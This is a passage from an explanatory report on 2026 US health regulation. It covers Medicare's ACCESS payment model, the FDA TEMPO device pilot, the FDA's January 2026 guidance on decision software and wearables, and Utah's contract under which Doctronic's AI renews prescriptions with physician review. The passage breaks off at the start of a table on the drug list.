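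With a 40% success rate, the organization loses $67,200, which is 20% of Medicare's annual payment but 40% of the withheld amount. The request for applications works through this case and applies the 20% reduction to the whole year's payment, which leaves a final payment of $100,800. CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) is less clear, because it describes the 50% threshold as the condition for receiving the full withheld amount. That could suggest the reduction applies only to the withheld amount, which would make the final payment $134,400.

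An organization receives no final payment if 25% or fewer of its patients meet the targets. Between 25% and 50%, each additional patient who meets them brings in $672. Above 50%, further successes add nothing, so an organization earns the same whether 50% or 90% of its patients meet the targets. CMS also has other ways to encourage better results. It intends to publish each organization's outcomes, adjusted for how sick its patients were, and according to its request for applications, the threshold will rise in later years.

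The delay in payment is also a burden, because the organization has to treat its patients for six months without any Medicare income and then wait for CMS to settle the accounts, which it does twice a year. Patients who enrolled on the first day of ACCESS will finish their year in July 2027. Even with early reporting, no organization could record a final success before January 2027, so ACCESS had produced no final results by December 2026.

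### Why low fixed payments favor automated care

A payment of $420 a year, including the patient's share, is $35 a month. If an hour of a nurse's time costs $60, Medicare's $336 share would cover about five and a half hours a year, with nothing left for software, a blood pressure cuff or the cost of finding patients. In the depression track, Medicare's $144 would cover less than two and a half hours. An organization that relies on staff talking regularly with patients would struggle to break even.

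Most of the cost of software comes before the first patient enrolls, so sending 1,000 more reminders or checking 1,000 more blood pressure readings costs very little. A company that grows from 1,000 patients to 10,000 receives ten times the revenue without needing ten times the staff, and it keeps whatever it saves by using fewer clinicians.

CMS chose flat payments partly because each additional act of technology-based care generally costs little, according to its request for applications. In that document, CMS compares ACCESS with the way companies price AI services, citing a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. CMS also feared runaway costs if it paid ordinary fees for software.

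The rules on patient contact also make automation easier. To bill, an organization must show that it is actively providing care, but periodic check-ins can be enough. CMS does not require any particular kind of encounter beyond what is clinically appropriate.

CMS lets an outside primary care doctor bill about $30 for reviewing an update from an ACCESS organization and recording a short note, up to roughly $100 a year per patient in each track. For a patient with depression, the doctor could earn more than half as much for reviewing three updates as the organization earns for a year of treatment.

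Paying for results at such low rates could lead organizations to employ too few clinicians to notice when the software is wrong or a patient needs other care. It could also lead to overtreatment, because more medication is often the quickest way to bring down blood pressure or blood sugar, and the organizations do not pay for the drugs. An older patient whose blood pressure falls too far may faint, but would still count as a success on the blood pressure measure. CMS says it will look for excessive treatment in its data and can remove organizations that persist in it.

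### Objections to the payments, and CMS's replies

After CMS published the rates, providers and digital health companies questioned whether they could afford to take part, according to *Assessing ACCESS* by the consulting firm McDermott+. The firm also points to the strict reporting rules and payments that stay the same however sick the patient is.

CMS defends the rates by saying that it based them on the resources it expects each track to need, and that drugs, tests and scans are paid for separately. It expects care to cost less after the first year, once an organization knows the patient. These arguments are more convincing for a company already using its software than for a clinic that would have to build or buy it. CMS has not shown that organizations can deliver good care at these rates, but the trial will test this, among other things.

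The reporting rules add to the cost. An organization that misses the 60-day deadline for a patient's first measurements must stop providing ACCESS services and enroll the patient again. Further reports are due about every three months. Patients can report their own weight and answer questionnaires, but they cannot simply tell the organization their blood pressure.

Flat payments also give organizations a reason to choose easier patients. CMS addresses this mainly by setting targets under which patients can count as successes by improving from their own starting points. Someone who begins with a systolic blood pressure of 160 has to reach only 145, so organizations have less reason to avoid that person. CMS also forbids organizations to exclude an entire condition from a track. And because only half the patients must succeed, an organization can take some difficult cases and still meet the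 requirement.

This reply addresses patients whose readings start out high, but it does less for those with several illnesses. A patient with kidney disease alone must meet targets for blood pressure and weight. One who also has diabetes and high cholesterol must meet four targets, but the payment is still $420. Nor does the payment change for poverty, poor memory or an unstable home, which can make any of the targets harder to reach.

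When a patient already meets every target at enrollment, CMS normally pays the lower rate for later years. In the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks, however, it pays the full first-year rate if another clinician referred the patient. An organization could thus receive $420 for keeping a patient at targets they had already met. CMS may have wanted to encourage referrals, but this exception weakens its case that the program rewards improvement.

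Organizations can have some influence over whom they attract, even if they cannot openly turn people away. They choose where to advertise, and an app will appeal most to people who are comfortable using apps. CMS plans to adjust the published results for patients' health, which may make this selection easier to see, but the adjustment does not affect payment.

### The first participants and the 2027 expansion

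By April 2026, CMS had accepted more than 150 organizations, most of which had never treated Medicare patients, according to PALTmed (2026). CMS then moved the application deadline from April 1 to May 15 to let more join. Nearly 200 organizations were taking part when ACCESS started on July 5, according to O'Reilly's *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*, written for the American Medical Association. This turnout shows considerable interest despite the complaints about the rates, but it is weaker evidence of whether the organizations can make money, since some may accept early losses to enter a market as large as Medicare.

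Other insurers could expand that market. In February, private and public health plans covering 165 million Americans pledged to adopt payments similar to those in ACCESS, according to CMS's *Innovation Insights*. CMS offers them its billing codes, a model contract and the software code for calculating payment reductions. A company could then use the same system for patients of all ages.

CMS announced an expansion in September, ten weeks after ACCESS began. From spring 2027, the program will add tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), substance use disorders and quitting tobacco, bringing the total to eight. CMS will also extend payments for chronic joint and muscle pain beyond the original one year. Vaidya (2026) reports both changes in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*.

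The new tracks include patients at greater risk. Heart failure and COPD can worsen within days and put a person in the hospital, so slow or mistaken advice could harm these patients more than it would someone with mildly high cholesterol. CMS made the decision before any patient had completed a year in the program, so it had no results from the first four tracks.

In November, CMS was mailing letters about ACCESS to people with Medicare. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) advised community pharmacists to prepare for patients' questions.

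### TEMPO: using devices before the FDA has authorized them

ACCESS organizations must follow the FDA's device rules, which could have kept out many newer products. The program pays for improvements in conditions such as diabetes, and software sold for that purpose generally needs FDA authorization.

In its TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, its power to leave a legal requirement unenforced, only for devices that ACCESS organizations use in care covered by ACCESS. The manufacturer can be an ACCESS organization or supply one. It still needs FDA authorization to sell the device for the same medical purpose outside ACCESS-covered care.

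The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* sets out who can apply. The manufacturer must be based in the United States. Its product must legally be a device, be for patients with a condition in one of the original four ACCESS tracks, and not already be authorized for the proposed use. Clinicians must supervise the treatment, and the device must not pose a potentially serious risk to patients. An app on an ordinary phone can qualify, since the FDA allows products that run on general-purpose computers, according to its training slides.

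Applications have two stages. The manufacturer first emails a statement of interest, which identifies the device, describes its proposed use and lists the requirements the manufacturer wants the FDA not to enforce. The FDA does not require evidence of safety at this stage. It began accepting these statements on January 2, 2026.

The FDA then asks selected applicants for more. Among other things, it suggests that they send:

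- data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed;
- reasons to expect that it could benefit patients;
- a description of how the company controls the quality of its product;
- a plan to reduce risks and to collect data on how the device performs in use;
- performance goals and a plan for the statistical analysis;
- a timetable for seeking authorization.

The FDA plans to choose about ten manufacturers for each of the four tracks, or up to 40 in total, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

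### What the FDA waives and what it gets in return

The FDA decides for each device which requirements not to enforce. The most important requirement is authorization before sale. A manufacturer can also ask for relief from the rules on investigational devices, which normally govern studies of unauthorized products, and from FDA regulations on informed consent and review by an independent ethics board.

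Patients still have to agree to the device's use. CMS requires ACCESS organizations to tell them that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data. The FDA's usual consent rules for research also require an explanation of foreseeable risks and alternative treatments. Unless a manufacturer's agreement with the FDA keeps those rules in force, TEMPO patients could receive less information than volunteers in an ordinary device study.

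In return, the manufacturer must collect data on how the device performs and report them to the FDA. The agency suggests interim reports, for example every six months, on harm to patients, newly discovered risks and progress toward authorization. CMS separately receives the health measurements that determine ACCESS payments. In its launch announcement, the FDA describes the arrangement as better suited to digital products, which developers revise often and quickly.

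Data from daily use can reveal problems that a small study would miss, such as patients who stop wearing a sensor after a month, but they make it harder to tell whether the device works. An ACCESS patient may get a new drug, advice from a nurse and an app in the same week, and if the patient's blood sugar falls, it will be unclear which of them helped. CMS uses a control group to compare the whole program with ordinary care, so its evaluation cannot isolate the effect of one device either. A manufacturer that is also an ACCESS organization has a further conflict of interest, because the results it reports affect its income as well as its chance of authorization.

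The FDA expects every manufacturer to leave the pilot by using the data it has collected to apply for authorization, through 510(k) clearance or another route. The agency discusses a timetable with each company rather than setting a common deadline. Outside the pilot, manufacturers still generally may not offer a device for that medical use without authorization.

A law firm's article on JD Supra, *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*, suggests that TEMPO could change how makers of digital devices compete and what the FDA expects before authorizing their devices. Companies in the pilot can gain customers and data while their competitors wait for clearance, though only one company has had that advantage so far.

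### Dexcom, the only company selected

On July 22, 2026, more than two weeks after ACCESS began, the FDA announced that it had chosen Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, for the TEMPO pilot. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) lists no other manufacturer. The agency is still considering statements of interest and has set no closing date.

The product is the Dexcom Glucose Health Program, for use in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks. It combines glucose sensor readings with information on diet, sleep and physical activity, and uses AI to give patients advice, according to pharmaphorum's *Dexcom is first to join FDA/CMS health tech pilot*. Its proposed uses are to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and possibly to lower HbA1c in people with prediabetes. The FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether TEMPO devices are effective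 for the uses under study.

Dexcom was a cautious first choice because it had long experience with glucose sensors and its program gives patients and clinicians information and advice without prescribing anything. For patients with prediabetes, the ACCESS payment target is an HbA1c below 6.5%, which many would probably meet without the program. Meeting it would be weak evidence that the program works, so the FDA will need a stricter measure to judge Dexcom's claim that the program can lower HbA1c.

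### Doctronic's place in the two programs

Doctronic is not part of TEMPO. Its participation in ACCESS is unconfirmed because CMS's rules and payment documents do not list the participating organizations.

TEMPO would be an awkward fit for Doctronic. The company says its AI practices medicine and so falls under state law, but a TEMPO applicant has to accept that its product is a medical device. TEMPO also requires clinicians to supervise treatment. Doctronic could probably meet that condition while physicians check every renewal, but this would be harder in the later phases of the Utah pilot, when the AI sends prescriptions before any physician looks at them.

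ACCESS suits Doctronic's business better because it pays for long-term care of common conditions and allows organizations to manage medications. Doctronic would need to enroll in Medicare as a provider and give up ordinary Medicare fees for its ACCESS patients, including any for video visits. It would also have to follow the licensing law of each state where it treated these patients, and Utah's waiver applies only in Utah.

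Even there, renewals alone would earn little. Timely renewals can help patients whose blood pressure is already under control keep it there. But a patient who starts the year with a systolic pressure of 160 probably needs a higher dose, a different drug or a change in habits, which renewing the old prescription doesn't provide.

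## January 2026: the FDA narrows its oversight of decision software and wearables

On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed its rules for whole classes of products by revising two guidance documents, one on clinical decision support software and the other on general wellness products. In TEMPO, the agency relaxes its rules only for selected devices used in care covered by ACCESS.

The FDA uses guidance documents to explain how it currently reads the law and where it plans to enforce it. Unlike regulations, they do not bind the agency or companies, but developers rely on them to judge whether a product needs FDA review. The FDA did not seek comments on these two documents before issuing them. Anyone can still comment, though the agency may not act on comments until it next revises the relevant document.

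### The announcement at CES

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the documents as AI policy. "There's an AI revolution," he said in a video from the Las Vegas fair, according to MeriTalk's *FDA issues AI guidance for wearables, decision support tools*. The broader AI framework he promised would be "smarter and more forward-thinking," according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA adapts with the times on digital health* (2026).

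Yet the two documents mention AI only once, in the phrase "AI/ML techniques," which appears in a list of methods that a developer of decision software might describe to users. The rules depend on a product's purpose, data and users, so they apply the same test to a neural network as to a simple formula. Makary's description was still partly fair, because many new wearables and decision tools use AI. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) lists tools based on generative AI among those that can reach the market more easily.

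Makary went further in remarks to Fox News about products that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google. "We're not going to outrun that lion," he said, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). He said the FDA would not shut down such a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. But neither document exempts general chatbots, and the FDA still counts software that advises patients about their care as a device, which also matters for Doctronic.

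### The four criteria for decision software

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision software is not a device if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
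3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern the data. Software can avoid device rules if it reads a radiologist's written report, but not if it reads the scan itself. The FDA similarly distinguishes single measurements from repeated ones. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The agency concedes that the two lie on a continuum.

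The fourth criterion could be the hardest for AI developers to meet. The FDA recommends that they identify the data the software uses, describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and tell the user when a patient's information is missing. In one FDA example, a developer trained a program on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA would regulate it as a device because doctors cannot see which variables influenced its advice or whether the cases resemble their own patients. Developers of large AI models may struggle to meet the same standard because they often cannot fully explain a particular answer themselves.

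Congress also let the health secretary bring software that meets all four criteria back under device rules. The secretary must first give notice, take public comment, and find that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### How the FDA's reading changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA had proposed a middle category of decision software that would legally be a device but receive enforcement discretion. Its final guidance in 2022 dropped that category, according to the National Law Review. The agency also interpreted the third criterion strictly, so software failed it by giving a single recommendation, a time-critical recommendation, or a score for a person's risk of having a disease.

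King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that this contradicted the statute, which says only that the software must support or provide recommendations to a professional. A program that recommends one drug is still making a recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that the current chairman of the Senate health committee was among the critics who said the FDA had added conditions without a clear basis in the law. McCarty's *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (2026) says the 2022 document "set a dismal record for pushback."

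The 2026 guidance gives the critics much of what they wanted:

| Type of software | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one recommendation | Device | Still a device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Gives a disease risk score | Device | The same discretion covers some longer-term predictions |
| Gives time-critical advice | Device | Device |
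| Analyzes continuous sensor readings | Device | Device |

The discretion applies only to software that meets the other three criteria, so software that bases a single recommendation on a scan or a stream of sensor readings still falls under device rules.

Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. The law firm Cooley called the updates incremental in the subtitle of *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) described the FDA's activity that week as a significant shift. Cooley's description fits the decision-software guidance, since the FDA kept most of its interpretation of the statute, but the practical change is large for a developer whose product gives a single answer.

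The FDA reissued the decision-software guidance on January 29 with what it called a minor correction. It deleted references to time-critical decisions from the pages on the third and fourth criteria, to match the policy of January 6. Software for urgent decisions remains a device, because the fourth criterion requires that a professional be able to review the basis for the software's advice, and the FDA still says that a professional is unlikely to have time to do so.

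On January 7, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinically evaluating medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin. Three weeks later, the reissued document still listed a paper with the same title among the agency's existing policies and linked to a copy from an international forum of regulators.

### What changed for wearables

The FDA had last revised its wellness policy in 2019. The test for low risk has not changed, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 guidance on general wellness devices*. A product fails the test if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific controls. The main change concerns noninvasive products that measure or estimate what is happening in the body.

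The 2019 policy was unclear about how the FDA would treat these readings. Makary told the CES audience that the FDA had allowed pulse rate and oxygen saturation in some wellness products but no other measurements, according to The Daily Upside's *Wearable devices dominate CES as FDA loosens rules*. In July 2025, the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, the maker of a fitness wearable, for offering daily blood pressure estimates without clearance. The agency cited the company's promise of "medical grade" insights, the National Law Review reports.

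The 2026 policy treats blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose and heart rate variability alike. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) allows a product to show any of them for wellness purposes if it meets six conditions:

- It is noninvasive and is not an implant.
- It does not use a technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.
- Its maker does not intend it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.
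- Its maker does not intend it as a substitute for an FDA-authorized device.
- It does not prompt or guide a specific medical action.
- It does not show values that resemble clinical ones unless the maker has validated them, for example through its own tests or peer-reviewed research.

Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes this as a step back from the FDA's position in the WHOOP letter. The retreat is partial, since WHOOP could now offer blood pressure estimates as a wellness feature, but not if it promised "medical grade" readings. Henry Roberts, who presented the policy in an FDA webinar, said its basic tenets had not changed and that the agency had added clarity on noninvasive sensing. His description is accurate for the risk test but understates the change for companies that want to sell blood pressure wearables.

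The change may help makers of glucose wearables less than the headlines suggested. The FDA says, for example, that a patch with tiny needles, sold to show healthy people how food affects them, does not qualify because it pierces the skin. That leaves products such as watches and rings that estimate glucose from outside the body. In 2024, the agency warned consumers not to use watches and rings that claimed to do this. Any such product would now need validated readings, which may be difficult to achieve.

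### Four products under the new rules

| Product | Does the FDA plan to apply its device rules? |
|---|---|
| A wristband that shows blood pressure for fitness | No, if the maker has validated the readings |
| The same wristband, sold to detect hypertension | Yes |
| Software that suggests one drug to a physician | No, if it is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other three criteria |
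| Software that warns a physician of an emergency within minutes | Yes |

The fitness wristband closely matches one of the FDA's examples, a band that tracks sleep with a motion sensor and estimates pulse and blood pressure with a light sensor. The hypertension band could have identical parts and equally accurate readings, but it would still be a medical product because its maker claims it can detect a disease. The exclusion for decision software would not cover it either, because the band analyzes a sensor signal and advises a consumer.

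Suppose both bands show a reading of 150/95, which a doctor would consider high. The fitness band may display the number and tell the wearer that seeing a health professional could be helpful. It may not call the reading abnormal, name high blood pressure, compare the number with a clinical threshold, or send continuing alerts to help the wearer manage the condition. The band that detects hypertension could do more of this, but only within its FDA-authorized uses.

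The FDA's example for the drug software is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The example is odd because the rule covers cases with only one appropriate option, and many infections can be treated with any of several antibiotics. The FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that no other option is suitable, and it does not require the developer to submit proof. When several drugs are suitable, the program can show them as a ranked list, and it is then not a device at all if it meets all four criteria.

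Software that warns of emergencies remains under FDA oversight even if its warnings are accurate and only physicians see them. The FDA's examples include a program that searches patients' records for signs of stroke or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raises an alarm. Enforcement discretion can cover software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack, or the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The FDA sets no exact cutoff, so a developer whose software predicts events a week ahead has little guidance on whether it qualifies.

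The FDA treats software for urgent decisions differently because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. Time pressure makes both errors more likely because the doctor has less chance to check other information.

### The case for the change and the safety objections

Supporters have a good legal argument on single recommendations. The 2022 rule could also lead to worse software, because when only one treatment was suitable, a developer had to add unsuitable ones or accept device regulation. The law firm Frier Levitt welcomed the new guidance for giving developers "much-needed clarity."

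On wearables, Makary argued that the earlier distinctions between measurements "didn't always make a lot of sense from the outside." There seems to be little reason to treat a hiker's oxygen reading as a wellness feature but not the same hiker's blood pressure, if neither reading guides treatment. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA updates its general wellness device framework* (2026) notes that avoiding device rules can greatly affect a product's cost and launch date. The policy fits the health department's wider plan to use consumer technology against chronic disease.

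Industry groups welcomed the change, while some consumer advocates urged caution, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FDA relaxes rules for wearable health devices*. The FDA's own documents give reasons for concern. For wellness products, the agency is giving up review before sale, and it also does not plan to check whether a product is a device or, if it is, whether its maker follows the rules on labeling, manufacturing quality and reports of harm. The agency warns that qualifying under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

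A manufacturer must have evidence for its blood pressure readings, but it can run the tests itself and does not have to submit the results. The policy also forbids it to advertise clinical accuracy. This prevents exaggerated claims, but it gives buyers little help telling a carefully tested band from a poor one. If a band consistently reads ten points too low, its owner might put off seeing a doctor about high blood pressure, and the policy would not require the manufacturer to report the problem to the FDA.

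People will probably also use the readings medically. Someone who takes blood pressure drugs is unlikely to ignore a wristband's reading because the manufacturer sells the band for fitness. The FDA cannot do much about this because it bases its policy mainly on the maker's claims and the product's functions.

The FDA's concern about automation bias in decision software also applies to decisions that aren't urgent, though less strongly. Physicians are more likely to approve a recommendation without considering alternatives when the software gives a single answer instead of a ranked list. Under the fourth criterion, physicians get the reasons for a recommendation, which should limit this risk, but busy physicians may not read them. The FDA still oversees software whose errors could kill someone within hours, but it relies much more on clinicians to catch errors that cause harm over months.

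The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, lists wellness chatbots among the technologies whose regulatory status had become less clear. Its report, *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, says the 2026 update to the guidance only partially addresses the problem.

### The promised framework for AI

The FDA had not issued Makary's promised AI framework by early December 2026. The closest it had come was an August 18 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the agency had previously published several documents on AI devices but had never set out a comprehensive plan for regulating them.

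*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not provide a framework either. The FDA's page for the paper says that it proposes no change in policy and is not even draft guidance. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to adopt the paper's ideas or would need new authority. Those ideas are still the best available indication of what a framework might contain.

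One idea in the FDA's August paper is to judge risk by how much the AI does by itself and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. The FDA distinguishes four levels of autonomy: AI that provides information, directs someone else's action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts with full autonomy. The January guidance on decision software mainly determines which advisory tools fall outside device rules, whereas the August paper also covers AI that acts.

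The agency is also considering whether to evaluate AI somewhat as states evaluate doctors, a possibility that Utah's officials had raised with their medical board. A developer would first test the AI on standard sets of questions and cases. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by using past patients' records, having actors play patients, or running the AI alongside clinicians without letting it affect care. After the product went on sale, the developer would repeat some tests and have clinicians review samples of the AI's work.

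The FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for this monitoring. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the agency has offered this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to follow through. She also finds that the paper omits the basic question of how developers should define acceptable performance, which they need to do before testing a product. This is difficult when the AI can answer the same question in many ways and may keep changing after release.

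The paper contained 26 questions, and the public had until October 19 to answer them. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. MedTech Dive also reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

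Some experts would prefer a new law. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the government should regulate these systems, but not as commercial devices.

### The FDA after Makary

Makary resigned on May 12, 2026, after complaints from health industry executives, anti-abortion activists and vaping lobbyists, among others, as Perrone and Kim (2026) report in *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief*. He had led the agency for 13 months. Kyle Diamantas, the deputy commissioner for food, replaced him as acting commissioner, according to Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026). Diamantas was in charge when the FDA released its discussion paper.

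In November, the White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination as permanent FDA commissioner after support among Senate Republicans wavered, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). On November 30, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. She is a physician and a vaccine skeptic, according to Bettelheim's *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief* (2026). Scripps News' *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner* (2026) reports that she had been advising Kennedy and had previously worked at the FDA.

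The January guidance remained in effect after Makary left. His successors can revise it without Congress, as he did with the 2019 and 2022 policies, but only Congress can change the four criteria for decision software.

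## January 2026: how Utah lets Doctronic renew a prescription

Utah announced the Doctronic pilot on January 6, 2026. OAIP's Zach Boyd and Doctronic's Matt Pavelle had signed the contract for it on October 23, 2025, and Mark Steinagel, director of the Division of Professional Licensing, signed the next day. The contract's 12-month term began with the last signature. The service started in December, leaving about ten months of the first term for renewals.

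The contract, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), has three attachments: the list of rules the state will not enforce, Doctronic's proposal, and the formulary. Attaching the proposal made Doctronic's promises in it binding. If Doctronic skipped the identity check it had proposed, for example, it would be in breach and could lose its protection from enforcement. OAIP's director can approve changes to the proposal in writing after consulting the Division, so the safety procedures can change without a new contract.

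### The rules Utah set aside

The Division can take action against anyone who prescribes without a license. The contract lets Doctronic use its AI to authorize renewals of Utah residents' verified prescriptions, and the Division promises not to treat those renewals as unlicensed practice.

The Division also agrees not to enforce some rules of professional conduct against physicians and other providers who work for Doctronic. Every renewal names a human prescriber, but in the later phases that person may not have looked at the case before the drug goes out. The relief covers a provider who relies on the AI and acts only as the named prescriber, but not one who deals directly with the patient or another health professional. This wording fits the later phases best, since a physician who checks a case does more than act as the named prescriber.

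Utah's telehealth law still applies to the AI, with exceptions. The law requires providers to document a patient's history and symptoms and make referrals when necessary, and it restricts reliance on a medical history that the patient supplies. Under the contract, the AI meets these requirements if it follows the interview and escalation steps in Doctronic's proposal. The AI is exempt from holding a license in good standing and from keeping medical records and making them available to patients. Doctronic promised to log every decision for review so that regulators can trace how the AI reached an answer, but the telehealth law gives patients no right to those logs.

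All other laws stay in force, including federal law and Utah's rules on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure. Doctronic must get any other permits it needs, and patients keep their right to sue. The relief does not cover the company's chatbot or its video visits. Doctronic may not sell users' data or use that data for advertising, even in anonymous form, and it needs OAIP's written approval to mention the contract in its promotional materials.

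### How either side can end the contract

Either Doctronic or OAIP can end the contract at any time and for any reason, and the relief stops once notice arrives. The Division does not have this right.

OAIP also has a slower procedure for breaches, in which it can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If Doctronic cannot produce an adequate plan, the contract becomes void and the Division can enforce its rules again. The contract can also end if a change in the law affects one of its terms and the parties cannot agree on an amendment.

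The contract has no provision for patients who depend on the service when it ends. They would have to return to their own clinics for the next renewal.

### A routine renewal, step by step

Suppose a 58-year-old woman in Utah takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure. Her blood pressure is under control, but her prescription has no refills left. Ordinarily, she could ask her pharmacy to contact her doctor. In the pilot, she has to go to Doctronic's website herself. An expert interviewed by Drug Topics (2026) expected this to limit the service, because many patients learn that they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy may then contact their usual doctor.

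Before the AI discusses a patient's prescription, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share her data, and how to complain to OAIP. She must acknowledge this notice to continue. Both she and her pharmacy must be in Utah, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

She then creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside company. The proposal requires the identity check to meet a federal standard for online identity and names CLEAR and ID.me as likely providers. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the check typically compares a government-issued ID and a selfie with existing records. The check is also meant to stop people from opening several accounts to get extra supplies of a drug.

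Next she photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug, dose and instructions from the picture and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If it cannot read the label or match the name, it tells her it cannot help and gives her an email address for technical support. Under the proposal, the AI does not refer her to a physician at this point, so a smudged label could end the request.

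If the label passes, Doctronic queries Surescripts to see whether a doctor has written a newer prescription. In this case the record also shows 10 mg once a day, and the AI can begin its medical interview. The proposal divides the interview into eight parts. For lisinopril, they might go like this:

1. **Medication:** She confirms the drug, the dose, how often she takes it and that she swallows it as a tablet.
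2. **Reason for taking it:** She says it is for high blood pressure.
3. **Effectiveness:** She gives her recent blood pressure readings.
4. **Safety:** The AI asks about side effects, such as a dry cough or a swollen face.
5. **Interactions:** She lists her other drugs and supplements. Potassium tablets or regular use of ibuprofen would matter here.
6. **Changes in health:** She reports any new illness or hospital stay and whether she has had the recommended blood tests.
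7. **Allergies:** She confirms her allergies and mentions any new ones.
8. **Symptoms:** The AI asks about problems related to the drug or the condition, such as dizziness or chest pain.

These are sensible topics, and a hurried clinic might ask about fewer of them, but the AI cannot check most of the answers. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium without causing symptoms, and the patient may remember having a blood test without knowing the result. Surescripts would not show the result either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered this limitation in May when it discussed access to electronic health records.

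After the interview, the AI applies clinical guidelines to decide whether to renew. Because the pilot is in Phase 1, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal the AI approves before the prescription goes to the pharmacy the patient chose. The prescription is for a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. Pavelle told Fortune in January that the whole process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

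The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system. The prescription also names a Doctronic physician, and the company must give pharmacists a direct way to reach one. A pharmacist with a clinical concern can therefore send the case back before dispensing.

The woman's own doctor does not receive an alert, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, though Doctronic sends the refill data to Surescripts. A doctor who limits refills so that patients will return for a checkup could lose track of her. The proposal addresses this by limiting how many renewals she can get before she has to see a clinician licensed in Utah, but it gives no number and leaves the limit for each drug to the accepted standard of care. The visit can be by telehealth, so one of Doctronic's own $39 video visits would apparently count.

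### When the recorded dose differs

Now suppose a man uploads a photo of a similar bottle, also for 10 mg of lisinopril. His cardiologist raised the dose to 20 mg three weeks ago, and the newer prescription appears in Surescripts. The AI must escalate the case to a provider licensed in Utah. It cannot renew the dose on the bottle, even if the man insists it is correct, and it has no authority to change a treatment plan.

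The physician can ask the man what his cardiologist told him or call the cardiologist's office. The 20 mg tablets may be waiting at his pharmacy, in which case he needs no renewal. A physician who talks to him is practicing medicine in the usual way, and the contract's relief from the conduct rules no longer applies.

This safeguard works only if the change produced a new prescription. Doctors sometimes tell a patient by phone to take two of the tablets they already have, or to stop taking them. The label and the Surescripts record would then match, but both would be out of date. The AI could catch the mistake only if the patient mentioned the instruction in the interview.

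The AI must also escalate cases that fall outside clinical guidelines, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication from the drug. The published contract refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but does not list them. Patients can ask for a human physician at any point, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says they do not have to give a reason.

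### The drug list

The signed formulary has 192 entries. Each gives a drug's generic name, one or two conditions it treats, and a class. Some entries are combinations, so the same ingredient can appear several times. The entries fall into nine classes:

| Class | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
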